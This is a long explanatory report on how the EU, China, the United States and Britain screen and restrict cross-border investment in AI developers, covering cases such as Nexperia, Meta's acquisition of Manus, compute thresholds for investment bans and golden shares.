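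An Italian case from 2023 shows what such conditions can look like. The Chinese state company Sinochem owned 37 percent of the tire maker Pirelli, whose tires can carry sensors that collect data about vehicles, roads and locations. The Italian government was concerned that someone could feed this data into AI systems to build detailed models of cities and infrastructure. It let Sinochem keep its shares but barred it from directing Pirelli's management, and gave Camfin, an Italian shareholder, the right to propose the chief executive. The remedy resembles an American special security agreement. Although Pirelli is not an AI company, a government could impose the same remedy on an AI developer.

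The new regulation lists similar conditions, including changes to voting rights, limits on access to sensitive technology, and a duty to keep certain data in the EU. A state may prohibit a deal only if no milder measure would work.

### Nexperia

Governments use investment screening to review deals, so it is of little use against an owner who bought the company long ago. The Dutch government faced this problem with Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen that the Chinese company Wingtech had taken over in 2019. The Dutch screening law dates from 2023 and does not cover that takeover. On September 30, 2025, the economy minister instead used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential supplies. His order let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future in Europe. He said he feared the loss of crucial technology and chip production.

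A court in Amsterdam separately suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, at the request of other Nexperia managers, and put nearly all the shares under an outsider's management. The government had not bought any shares. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which finish most of its chips, and European carmakers warned that they would have to halt production. The minister suspended his order on November 19 after talks with Beijing, but the court's measures stayed in place.

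A government could try something similar at an AI developer if it had a suitable law. The Dutch act concerns the supply of goods, and it is unclear whether a model that customers use over the internet would count as a good. The new regulation will not fill this gap. It lets states review some unapproved deals for up to five years after completion, which would have been too short to cover the Nexperia deal, and it does not apply to any deal completed by January 17, 2028.

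### Who should decide?

The European Parliament wanted the Commission to decide cases that affect more than one member state, but the Council, which represents the national governments, refused. Mondaq's *A further step towards EU coordinated foreign direct investment screening* describes the result as closer to the Council's position. Raphaël Glucksmann, Parliament's lead negotiator, nevertheless welcomed it as "closing a chapter of European naivety" and accused member states of having let foreigners take over sensitive companies, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Protecting EU strategic sectors from risky foreign investments*.

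The best argument for letting the EU decide is that one country can get most of the benefits of an investment while others share the risks. If a foreign state gained influence over Mistral, businesses and agencies across Europe that use its models would be exposed, while France would get most of the investment and jobs. France might therefore accept a risk that Poland would not. But the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each state, and governments would have to share intelligence with a central authority that could overrule them. Wolters Kluwer adds that the EU has never agreed on what its common security interest is, so a central authority would have no clear standard to apply.

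More screening could also drive away money that European AI developers badly need. American venture firms led several of Mistral's early funding rounds, and European investors may not be able to replace them. In the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026), trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič says the rules preserve openness to foreign investment. The overall figures partly support him. Foreign acquisitions in the EU rose by 4 percent in 2025 even as more countries began screening, and governments cleared 87 percent of screened cases without conditions. New foreign ventures fell by 4.3 percent, which the Commission attributes to economic uncertainty. None of these figures covers AI separately, and nobody can count the investors who were deterred from applying.

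Delay is probably more dangerous to a small developer than refusal. A start-up with four months of cash cannot wait for an in-depth investigation with no deadline, although a government may decide early to prevent a bankruptcy. If the start-up has subsidiaries in several countries, its investor may need several approvals, and under the regulation, those governments need only try to align their timing. A single EU decision could be easier on investors than the present system, provided the Commission worked quickly.

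## How does China stop its AI companies from being sold or moved abroad?

China screens foreigners who want to buy into its companies, which is the main purpose of American, British and European screening laws, but it also restricts companies that want to leave. An AI developer founded in Beijing may need separate approvals to sell itself to a foreigner, send its technology or data abroad, list its shares overseas and set up a foreign parent company. In April 2026 the government used its power over foreign acquisitions to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, which had already moved to Singapore.

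### The approvals a company may need

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, were based in Shanghai.

| What Tarn wants to do | Rules | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Sell control to a foreigner | Foreign-investment security review | An office in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, which leads the system jointly with the commerce ministry |
| Transfer its model or training methods abroad | Technology export control | The commerce ministry, which writes the list of controlled technologies with the science ministry |
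| Send users' records abroad | Data export rules | The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator |
| List its shares in Hong Kong or New York | Overseas listing rules | The China Securities Regulatory Commission |
| Set up or fund a foreign company | Outbound investment rules | The NDRC and the commerce ministry, with the foreign-exchange regulator overseeing the money |

Under China's 2021 security review rules, a foreigner must file for review before gaining control of a company in an important sector, such as key technologies or internet services (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). Control includes the ability to materially influence a company's staffing, finances or technology. Tarn's cloud company might therefore need approval even though it has no votes, as it might in the EU.

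A case that goes through all three stages of review can take 105 working days, or about five months, and longer if officials extend the last stage. Officials may clear the deal, attach conditions or forbid it. Unlike CFIUS, they can also review ventures that a foreigner starts from scratch. Their decision cannot be appealed to a court or a higher office, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers, a directory of lawyers.

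China's technology export controls cover transfers such as patent licenses, trade secrets and technical services, as well as product shipments, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. A company may never export a banned technology, needs the commerce ministry's approval to export a restricted one, and only has to register its contracts for any other technology.

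China's data rules require the internet regulator to assess exports of "important data" and of sensitive personal information about 10,000 or more people in a calendar year, a threshold that a popular chatbot could reach in a day.

### How Manus left China and Meta bought it

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as analyzing stocks or booking tickets by operating a computer in the cloud. Its chief executive, Xiao Hong, previously founded a software company in Wuhan. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect, a company set up in April 2022, built the first version of Manus, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Chambers. A Singapore company with nearly the same name was set up in about 2023 and became the product's official developer.

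Manus became famous when it released the agent in March 2025, and Chinese state media and commentators called the company the next DeepSeek. That spring it raised $75 million from investors led by the American venture firm Benchmark. In the summer it moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore and closed its operations in China. By December it had 105 employees and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

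Manus announced on December 29, 2025 that it was joining Meta. Neither company published the price, which press estimates put between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. *Manus宣布恢复独立运营* (程, 2026) reports that Xiao was to become a vice president at Meta and that about 100 employees would join the Singapore branch of its AI laboratory. Meta also promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop serving China (Fortune, 2025). Those promises would have reassured American politicians but probably alarmed Beijing, because they meant a celebrated Chinese team was leaving permanently.

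On January 8, 2026, the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on export control, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and cross-border mergers. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. The headline said that Manus's leaders could not leave, but the article described guidance, not a formal exit ban. The ministry said on April 2 that it was not aware of the matter.

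The NDRC's security review office ordered Meta's acquisition of Manus undone on April 27. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the decision was a single sentence with no explanation, and it was the first to order a completed deal undone under the 2021 rules. Those rules let the parties explain themselves, change their plans or accept conditions before a ban, so Chambers suspects that the decision followed a failed negotiation. The published text doesn't show whether the parties did any of these things.

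### How far the companies have separated

Meta began to separate the two companies' systems about five weeks later. From the start of June, it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta also told its own staff to phase out Manus, and that Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

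The buyback was complicated because Meta had already paid earlier investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent. Manus had cut its ties with China, but in July Tencent was in talks to become its largest shareholder, according to a Reuters report cited in eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*.

Manus told users on August 11 that it would delete some of the data they had created since the sale. *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (AsiaOne, 2026) attributes the deletion partly to legal requirements in certain countries. Users could save their data and restore it afterwards. On September 1, Manus announced that it was independent again under its three founders. *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司* (晓静, 2026) notes that the announcement did not disclose who owned the company, how it would fund itself or how it had divided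 its intellectual property with Meta.

The operational split therefore appears largely complete, but outsiders cannot confirm that Meta gave everything back. Meta's engineers had about five months with Manus's staff and systems before the June cutoff, and they would keep what they learned even if Meta deleted the files and returned the shares.

### Was the Manus "project" still Chinese?

Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, so China needed a reason to treat the deal as foreign investment in China. The only hint of that reason in the order is that it forbids the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" instead of naming a company.

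Chambers reconstructs the likely argument for applying China's Foreign Investment Law to Meta's purchase of Manus. The law covers foreign investment made in China "directly or indirectly". Manus's research began in China, with Chinese engineers and a Beijing company in which Xiao still held 28 percent in early 2025. The move to Singapore changed the legal owner but kept much the same product, technology and team, so officials could treat the work in Beijing and Singapore as one continuing project. Meta's purchase then put that project under foreign control.

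The link to China is the hardest step to defend. The law applies to investment activity within China, and the review rules refer to buying the shares or assets of a domestic company. Manus had closed its Chinese operations months before Meta bought it. The order does not identify which companies, code, data or people belonged to the project. Chambers acknowledges that the order does not reveal the "precise statutory bridge" between them and the review.

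The strength of China's case depends largely on facts that neither side has published. If the Beijing company still owned code or patents that Manus used, Meta was buying control of something in China, and that case was strong. If the Singapore company had lawfully bought all the code and patents and the Beijing company was an empty shell, China was claiming authority over a business because of where it used to be.

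Lawyers also object that nobody can tell in advance how much connection to China brings a company under the rules. Chambers accepts that looking past the place of registration makes the rules hard to evade, but finds the boundary unclear. It also thinks the American case against TikTok had a much clearer basis, because ByteDance had bought an American business with American users. Zhou is more sympathetic to the Chinese position and treats substance over form as the governing principle. O'Melveny advises clients to assume that any AI company with Chinese origins may still be within Beijing's reach, though it does not defend the order.

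A court is unlikely to settle the question. In the Ralls case, American judges could require the government to share its unclassified evidence, but Manus and Meta have no comparable hearing under Chinese law after the decision.

The choice of law also helped the government. O'Melveny explains that neither technology export controls nor the data rules would have let it unwind a sale. Merger control would have allowed it, but the competition regulator would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasons.

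China could also pressure the parties without winning the legal argument. It could keep executives from traveling, and it had authority over Manus's Chinese investors. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, even though China blocks its apps. No public evidence shows which of these mattered most to Meta.

### Listing in Hong Kong

A developer can list in Hong Kong to raise foreign money without selling itself. The mainland's listing rules count Hong Kong as overseas. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, began trading there on January 8, 2026, the day the commerce ministry announced its inquiry into Manus. MiniMax, from Shanghai, followed a day later.

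Both first had to file with the securities regulator. Under rules from 2023, a company must file within three working days of applying to a foreign stock exchange, and the regulator can consult other ministries. The government may forbid a listing that it thinks would endanger national security. Registering the listed parent company offshore, as MiniMax did in the Cayman Islands, does not exempt a company from filing if at least half of its revenue, profit or assets come from China and its business or managers are mainly there.

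A stock market listing is probably easier for Beijing to accept than a sale because the founders, engineers and technology can stay where they are while many investors each buy a small part of the company. The government also keeps some power over later purchases because, as Zhou notes, a foreigner who buys shares on a stock exchange may face a security review if the purchase affects national security.

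Since April 2026, press reports have described new limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies. Such limits would go beyond the ordinary filing duty, which in civilian sectors applies only if the foreign investor gains control. An American fund that bought 5 percent of a Shanghai Tarn with no special rights would not normally have to file. If officials are blocking such stakes, they may be relying on private instructions, which founders would find harder to plan around than a published rule.

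### Rules for founders and staff who go abroad

On June 1, five weeks after the Manus order, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a regulation on outbound investment that took effect on July 1. Earlier rules required companies to register foreign investments or get them approved. According to Pillsbury, the regulation adds a security review and tougher penalties, including forced sales. Haynes Boone's *China’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) says that the NDRC and the commerce ministry will lead the reviews.

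The regulation also bans companies from transferring restricted technology indirectly by posting technical staff abroad or training people there, according to investingLive's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology and data transfers* (2026). If a Shanghai Tarn set up a Singapore company and sent ten engineers to teach its new employees a restricted training method, officials could treat the posting as an illegal transfer.

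Mayer Brown (2026) warns that even a founder's temporary presence in China, if the business needs it, may be enough to give the authorities jurisdiction under the regulation. As of June 2026, the government had not yet published the scope, procedure or thresholds of the new review.

Travel limits are harder to document. Press reports this year describe wider curbs on foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies. As with the Manus executives, people whom officials advise to stay may have little choice, even without a formal ban.

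### The draft export controls of October 2026

The list of controlled technologies was a weak tool against Manus. Chambers notes that the list's entry on AI interaction interfaces covered only those designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and Chambers could not show from public material that Manus's technology was on the list. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, along with 17 in medicine and solar power.

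The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 added technologies and restrict the other 26. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, says the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve defense, central government work or critical infrastructure. The restricted items would include some AI chip designs. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says the draft would more clearly define the limits on Chinese AI companies' expansion abroad.

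For a company like Tarn, the exemptions matter as much as the list. The table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model, based on the ministry's explanation to the state news agency Xinhua, reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

| What Tarn does with the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through a website, an app or their own software | Not a technology export |
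| Puts a small version on users' devices | Not a technology export |
| Runs it on Tarn's own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic license may be available |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's computers | An export that needs a license |
| Publishes it as open source | An export, with an automatic license |

Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be outside the controls altogether.

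Since October 16, before the list was final, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. This includes exports already under way. The ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), applies the duty to licenses and sales of technology, and to any change that makes a foreign entity the owner or actual controller of technology in China. A foreign purchase of Tarn could therefore require registration even if no file left the country, which would alert officials to a deal like the Manus one before it closed. Registration is not approval, though, and the duty lasts only until the revised list takes effect. Public comments on the list closed on November 15.

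The ministry's main stated reason is safety. It told Xinhua that AI tools for writing and altering malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defense and government systems, and that the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. It also said most AI technology would remain free to export and the changes targeted no particular country. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted by Global Times, gave a more commercial reason, which was to stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology.

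Both reasons fit parts of the draft. A ban on exporting tools for writing malicious code is a plausible safety measure, while limits on chip designs look more like protection for an industry. The treatment of open source is harder to reconcile with a fear of misuse, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model. The exemption for online access is easier to justify on safety grounds, because the developer can watch for abuse and cut off users. It also lets Chinese companies keep their foreign customers.

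Officials had considered stricter limits than those in the October draft, which does not restrict ordinary online access. Reuters reported in July that they had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### What founders and investors stand to lose

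Until the Manus order, building a product in China, moving to Singapore and selling to an American company looked like a good plan for a Chinese founder. O'Melveny expects the order to discourage similar deals. That prediction is reasonable, but there is no public count of the sales founders have abandoned or the investments they have lost.

The order could lower the value even of companies that never receive a foreign offer. Suppose investors think a start-up has a 30 percent chance of being sold to an American buyer for $2 billion and will otherwise go public at $1 billion. Its expected exit value is $1.3 billion. If investors conclude that Beijing would block every such sale, that value falls to $1 billion. Chinese buyers could make up part of the difference, but they would have less reason to bid high without American rivals.

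Chambers defends the policy, arguing that companies like Manus benefit from China's data, engineers and cheap electricity, and that selling them to American giants as soon as they succeed would hold back China's own industry. Manus's return gives this some support, because the founders still run the company and say they are developing products faster than ever, though they have an obvious interest in sounding confident.

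The policy may also change where founders start their companies. Those who expect to seek an American buyer have a reason to leave China before writing any code, because a company with no Chinese research behind it would be much harder to describe as a Chinese project. China would then lose the research as well as the company. The outbound rules and travel limits could slow these founders' departure, but they would have little effect on Chinese engineers already working in California.

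## Which investments in Chinese AI does the United States forbid?

Like China, the United States limits what its own investors may do abroad. Americans currently may not invest in a Chinese developer whose AI system is meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or whose system took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. They must report many other AI deals to the Treasury Department. A rule the department proposed in October 2026 would replace most of these distinctions with a ban on investing in any Chinese company that develops AI.

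### From an executive order to a statute

Members of Congress had been proposing limits on American investment in China since 2016, but President Biden created the first general program. His executive order of August 9, 2023 named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a "country of concern" and covered chips, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury's detailed rule took effect on January 2, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the Treasury kept the rule narrow to avoid unintended effects on the wider economy.

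On December 18, 2025, Congress wrote the program into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, so a President can no longer end it just by revoking Biden's order. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed the regulations needed to carry out the Act's changes. Public comments are due by December 7, and the Act requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. The 2025 rule applies until then, and the new one would not be retroactive, according to *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, by the law firm Wiley.

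### How the current rule works

The rule binds American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American parent company must also report deals by foreign companies it controls and take all reasonable steps to stop them from making banned ones. An American who works for a foreign fund may not knowingly direct a deal that would be illegal for an American investor.

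Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, is a private company in Shanghai, and an American venture fund wants to buy 5 percent of it. The rule covers the purchase even if the fund gets no board seat and no technical information. CFIUS could not review a foreign stake in an American company on those terms. The rule also covers joint ventures, operations built from scratch in China, and loans that can convert into shares or that carry board rights.

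If the deal is notifiable, the fund may invest but must tell the Treasury within 30 days after closing. The Treasury does not clear deals in advance as CFIUS does, so the fund must decide for itself whether a deal is notifiable or banned. The COINS Act should make this somewhat easier because, according to O'Melveny, it lets the Treasury publish a list of covered companies and give investors confidential, non-binding feedback on a planned deal.

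Under US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, an investor is responsible for what it knew and for what it would have learned from a reasonable and diligent inquiry. The fund should therefore ask Tarn who its customers are and how much computing power it used, have Tarn promise in the contract that its answers are true, and check them against public information. A refusal to answer would be a warning sign.

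Two exceptions matter most for AI:

- **Listed shares.** Americans may buy shares that trade on a stock exchange, in any country, if they get no more than standard minority protections. They can therefore own shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, which trade in Hong Kong.
- **Fund stakes.** An American may be a limited partner in a fund that makes such deals if it commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use its money for them.

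The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, whichever is larger. The fixed sum was $377,700 in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). The Treasury can also force an investor to sell a banned stake, and a willful violation is a crime.

The first fine was for a very small deal. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi, whose group includes the start-up investor Plug and Play, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai developer of AI for robots. Amidi did not report the deal. The Treasury found it through its own monitoring and fined Amidi $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). 信報財經新聞 reports that the department imposed the fine in July 2026 but announced it only in October.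 Twice the investment was about $185,000, which was less than the fixed sum, so the fixed sum was the maximum fine. Amidi paid a little over half of it. The case shows that the Treasury will pursue a reporting failure over a very small investment, but not that it can find a large deal that someone has tried to hide.

### The tests for AI

The current rule classifies AI developers by what their systems are for and how much computing was used to train them. A system needs to meet only one test, and if an investment falls under both a ban and a duty to notify, the ban applies.

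| The Chinese company's AI system | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or the company intends such a use | Banned | Banned |
| Is designed for such a use, but not only for that | Notifiable | Banned |
| Is intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) or controlling robots | Notifiable | Banned |
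| Took more than 10^25 operations to train | Banned | Banned |
| Took more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA | Banned | Banned |
| Took more than 10^23 operations | Notifiable | Banned |
| Meets none of these tests | Unrestricted | Banned |

An operation here is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The tests count all the operations in training, regardless of how many chips the developer used or how long training took. Engineers usually estimate the total for a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on, and then by six. For each parameter and token, roughly two of the six operations go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct the parameter.

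If the Shanghai Tarn trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13, or 9.6 × 10^24, operations. The American fund may invest but must notify the Treasury, provided the model is not meant for a banned use. With 17 trillion tokens, training takes 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the limit of 10^25, so the investment is illegal even though the model would hardly be more dangerous.

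Competitive Chinese language models have been far above the notification threshold for years. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Alibaba's largest open Qwen2.5 model has about 73 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 7.9 × 10^24 operations. Both models are below the threshold for a ban.

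Newer Chinese models are harder to check against the 10^25 limit because developers often leave out one of the numbers needed. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model with more than a trillion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, but did not say how many parameters the model uses for each token. More than about 46 billion would put it over the limit. That is less than 5 percent of the total, and V3 uses 5.5 percent, so Qwen3-Max may well be over. The leading Chinese models of late 2026 are probably larger still. An outside investor often has to ask the company for the missing number, which is one reason the duty to inquire matters.

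The amount of computing used to train a model is also an imperfect measure of what it can do. A developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs or uses better methods can get similar abilities from far fewer operations.

### What the proposed rule would add

The proposal would drop the computing thresholds and ban investment in any company in a country of concern that develops a "super intelligence system", the Trump administration's term for an AI system. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes the change to AI advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. It interprets the new definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as software agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. American venture funds would be barred from investing in a Shanghai company that makes a translation app,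 as well as one that makes software for choosing military targets.

The Treasury's proposal would add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the list of countries. The COINS Act also named Venezuela, but only while it remained under the Maduro regime, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Wiley's list of the countries in the proposal leaves Venezuela out. The proposal would also add supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which Congress required, and biotechnology, which the Treasury chose to include. The biotechnology ban would cover brain-computer interfaces and the use of biological systems to make medicines and biofuels, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

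The proposal would ban any notifiable deal if the target is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. This would matter more for chips than for AI, because some chip deals would still be notifiable.

*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. If the $50,000 exception only removes the duty to notify and does not cover banned deals, it would do almost nothing for people investing in AI developers, because nearly all their deals would be banned. Amidi's investment was above the $50,000 limit, so the exception would not apply to it.

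Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much would change. For AI, Rhodium's "big swing" is a better description than Wiley's "modest", because the last row of the table covers every Chinese AI start-up that now falls entirely outside the rule. Wiley is describing the changes to the countries and technologies, and its view has some support because the basic system of bans and notices would survive.

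Rhodium Group sees the proposal as a sign that competition with China firmly limits how far President Trump will go to make deals with Beijing. It also expects friction with allies. American executives at foreign companies would have to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct, which would make them a liability to their employers, while European rivals could keep investing freely. Rhodium therefore thinks the administration will press its trading partners to adopt similar rules.

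### Did Benchmark's investment in Manus break the rule?

The best-known test of the current rule is an investment in Manus, the AI-agent company that was sold to Meta before China ordered the sale undone. Benchmark led the investment in the spring of 2025, and Semafor reported that May that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the new restrictions covered the investment. The answer depended on whether Manus was a Chinese company and whether it developed a covered AI system.

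A company counts as Chinese under the current rule if it is registered or headquartered in China, if its managers run it mainly from there, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. Manus's Singapore company helped Benchmark's case for its investment in Manus, but the headquarters and most of the staff left China only after the deal. Rhodium writes that the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move. If the test is where managers ran the company on the day of the deal, the later move should not have mattered much.

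Benchmark's stronger defense probably rested on the second question. Manus had built its agent largely on models that other companies had trained, including Anthropic's Claude. If only Manus's own training counted, the agent might have been below every threshold, and the tasks it did, such as booking tickets or analyzing stocks, are not listed uses. If the training of the underlying models counted too, the agent could have been above 10^25 operations, which would have made the investment illegal rather than notifiable. The deal could therefore fall into any of the three categories, depending on how the rule was read.

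The Treasury has not announced an answer. It described the Amidi penalty of October 2026 as the first under the program, so it had not fined Benchmark by then. It may have accepted Benchmark's arguments, or dropped the inquiry because those arguments were hard to rebut.

The proposed rule would settle most of this in the Treasury's favor. Software agents would count as AI systems regardless of who trained the model. A company would count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China, or if a Chinese citizen or entity could direct its management. The second test would make it much harder for a start-up to avoid the restrictions by moving, and could also block American investment in a company run by a Chinese founder in Singapore who has never done business in China. The United States could soon treat a company like Manus as Chinese because of who runs it, whereas China did so because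 of where Manus's work began.

### Does keeping American money out slow Chinese AI?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the aim is to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). One objection is that China does not need American money. Its government can finance AI developers through state funds, and the country has rich private investors such as Tencent. If Chinese money replaces American money, the ban costs American investors their profits and has little other effect.

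US officials reply that investors bring more than money. Biden's order cited "intangible benefits" such as managerial help, a better reputation, and introductions to skilled staff, customers and other investors. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". A state fund could match Benchmark's money more easily than it could match the firm's experience of building software companies.

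This reasoning also explains the exception for listed shares, since someone who buys 100 shares of MiniMax on an exchange gives the company no advice. The argument for a ban is strongest for young companies with experienced venture investors and much weaker for a large company like Alibaba, which already has plenty of managers and contacts.

Nobody has shown how much these benefits speed up a Chinese developer, and Manus fits the theory poorly because it left China and sold itself to an American company after Benchmark invested. American money may have helped draw the team away from China until Beijing intervened. One case is weak evidence, but a flat ban would also prevent any other investments that draw developers away from China.

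There is little evidence on how much American money is at stake. Weinstein and Luong (2023), in *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, counted 401 deals involving American investors between 2015 and 2021, or about 57 a year. These were 17 percent of all investment deals in Chinese AI companies. The Treasury Department received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of its program, which is also about 57 a year. The two figures are not directly comparable because the notifications include chip deals and leave out banned, exempt and unreported ones. Still, they suggest that American investors had not stopped investing.

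Neither count gives much indication of the amounts invested, since one notification might concern a stake like Amidi's and the next a stake hundreds of times larger. A flat ban would also end most of the AI notifications, which are one of the few ways the government learns where American money is going.

The Chinese government's reported limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies will make the effect of the American ban even harder to measure. If the number of deals falls in 2027, either country's restrictions could be the cause.

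## What powers does a golden share give in Britain and China?

A golden share gives the state special powers under a company's own rules. In Britain, it typically lets ministers block a few changes, such as a foreign investor taking a large stake or the sale of a submarine-reactor business. In China, a state fund usually takes about 1 percent of a subsidiary, along with a board seat and a say over what the subsidiary's apps publish.

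### How one share can outweigh the rest

In Britain, a golden share is a single share that forms its own class. A company's articles of association, its rulebook, can give different classes of shares different rights. For a golden share, the articles list certain decisions that have no effect unless its holder consents in writing. Shareholders can normally change the articles with 75 percent of the votes cast.

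Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, were British, and the government held a £1 special share with no vote but a veto over any sale of Tarn's model weights. The founders have 80 percent of the votes, so they could delete the veto from the company's articles of association. To prevent this, the articles must also require the government's consent to any change to the veto clause. Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022) list the clauses that nobody may change without the government's consent, and the list includes the clause that contains it.

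Dilution also doesn't weaken a golden share. If Tarn doubled its number of shares to raise money and the state fund bought none, the fund's stake would fall from 9 percent to 4.5 percent. The government's veto would stay the same, because it comes from the class of share rather than the size of the holding. The British government can give up its Rolls-Royce share at any time by having the company buy it back for £1.

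Acquiring such a share is the hard part. British ministers created most of theirs in the 1980s and 1990s, when they were selling state-owned companies and could write the companies' articles of association themselves. Tarn has never belonged to the state, so either its shareholders would have to agree, perhaps in return for money or for approval of a deal, as at U.S. Steel in 2025, or Parliament would have to pass a law.

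### Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems

The engine maker Rolls-Royce and the arms company BAE Systems each have a special share that only the government may hold. Both companies' articles call it a "cardinal principle" that the company should stay under British control. Rolls-Royce's articles limit each foreign shareholder to less than 15 percent of the votes, while BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) allow up to 15 percent. BAE's articles also count a British company as foreign if foreigners make up at least a third of its directors or hold over 30 percent of its votes. Rolls-Royce's articles do so only if both conditions are met.

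The company's own directors enforce the cap. They give the foreign holder notice to sell enough shares within 21 days, and the holder cannot vote the shares covered by the notice in the meantime. If the holder doesn't sell, the directors arrange the sale and give the holder the proceeds.

The cap applies to each foreign holder separately, so ten unconnected foreign funds with 9 percent each could together own 90 percent of either company. It also limits only votes, not investment or contracts. A similar rule at Tarn would not affect the cloud company, whose 30 percent stake carries no votes, however much Tarn depended on its computers.

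Rolls-Royce's chair and chief executive must each be a British, American or EU citizen, and at least one of them must be British, as must at least half of the directors. If the chief executive is not British, a committee of security-cleared British directors handles sensitive UK matters, and the most senior official in the nuclear business must be British. BAE's articles also set citizenship rules for directors, which the company cannot change without the government's consent.

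The two shares differ most on disposals. Rolls-Royce needs the government's consent to sell a material part of the whole group or of the business that makes nuclear propulsion for submarines. A part is material if it accounts for at least 25 percent of net assets or average profits, or if its price is at least 25 percent of net assets. For example, if the nuclear business had net assets of £2 billion, selling a unit with net assets of £400 million for £400 million would fall below the asset and price thresholds, at 20 percent. The government could still block the sale if the unit earned 30 percent of the business's average profits. It can also block a voluntary winding-up of the company.

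BAE's special share protects who controls the company, but it doesn't let the government veto disposals of its assets. The clauses that set out the two shares' rights don't give the government a director either. The government's representative may attend shareholders' meetings, but would learn far less there than at board meetings.

### The BAA ruling, and what Brexit changed

The British government kept a special share in BAA, the operator of Heathrow and six other airports, when it privatized the company in 1987. BAA needed the government's consent to wind itself up or dispose of certain airports, and its articles stopped almost any investor, British or foreign, from holding more than 15 percent of the votes. The European Commission sued, arguing that these rules restricted the free movement of capital between EU countries.

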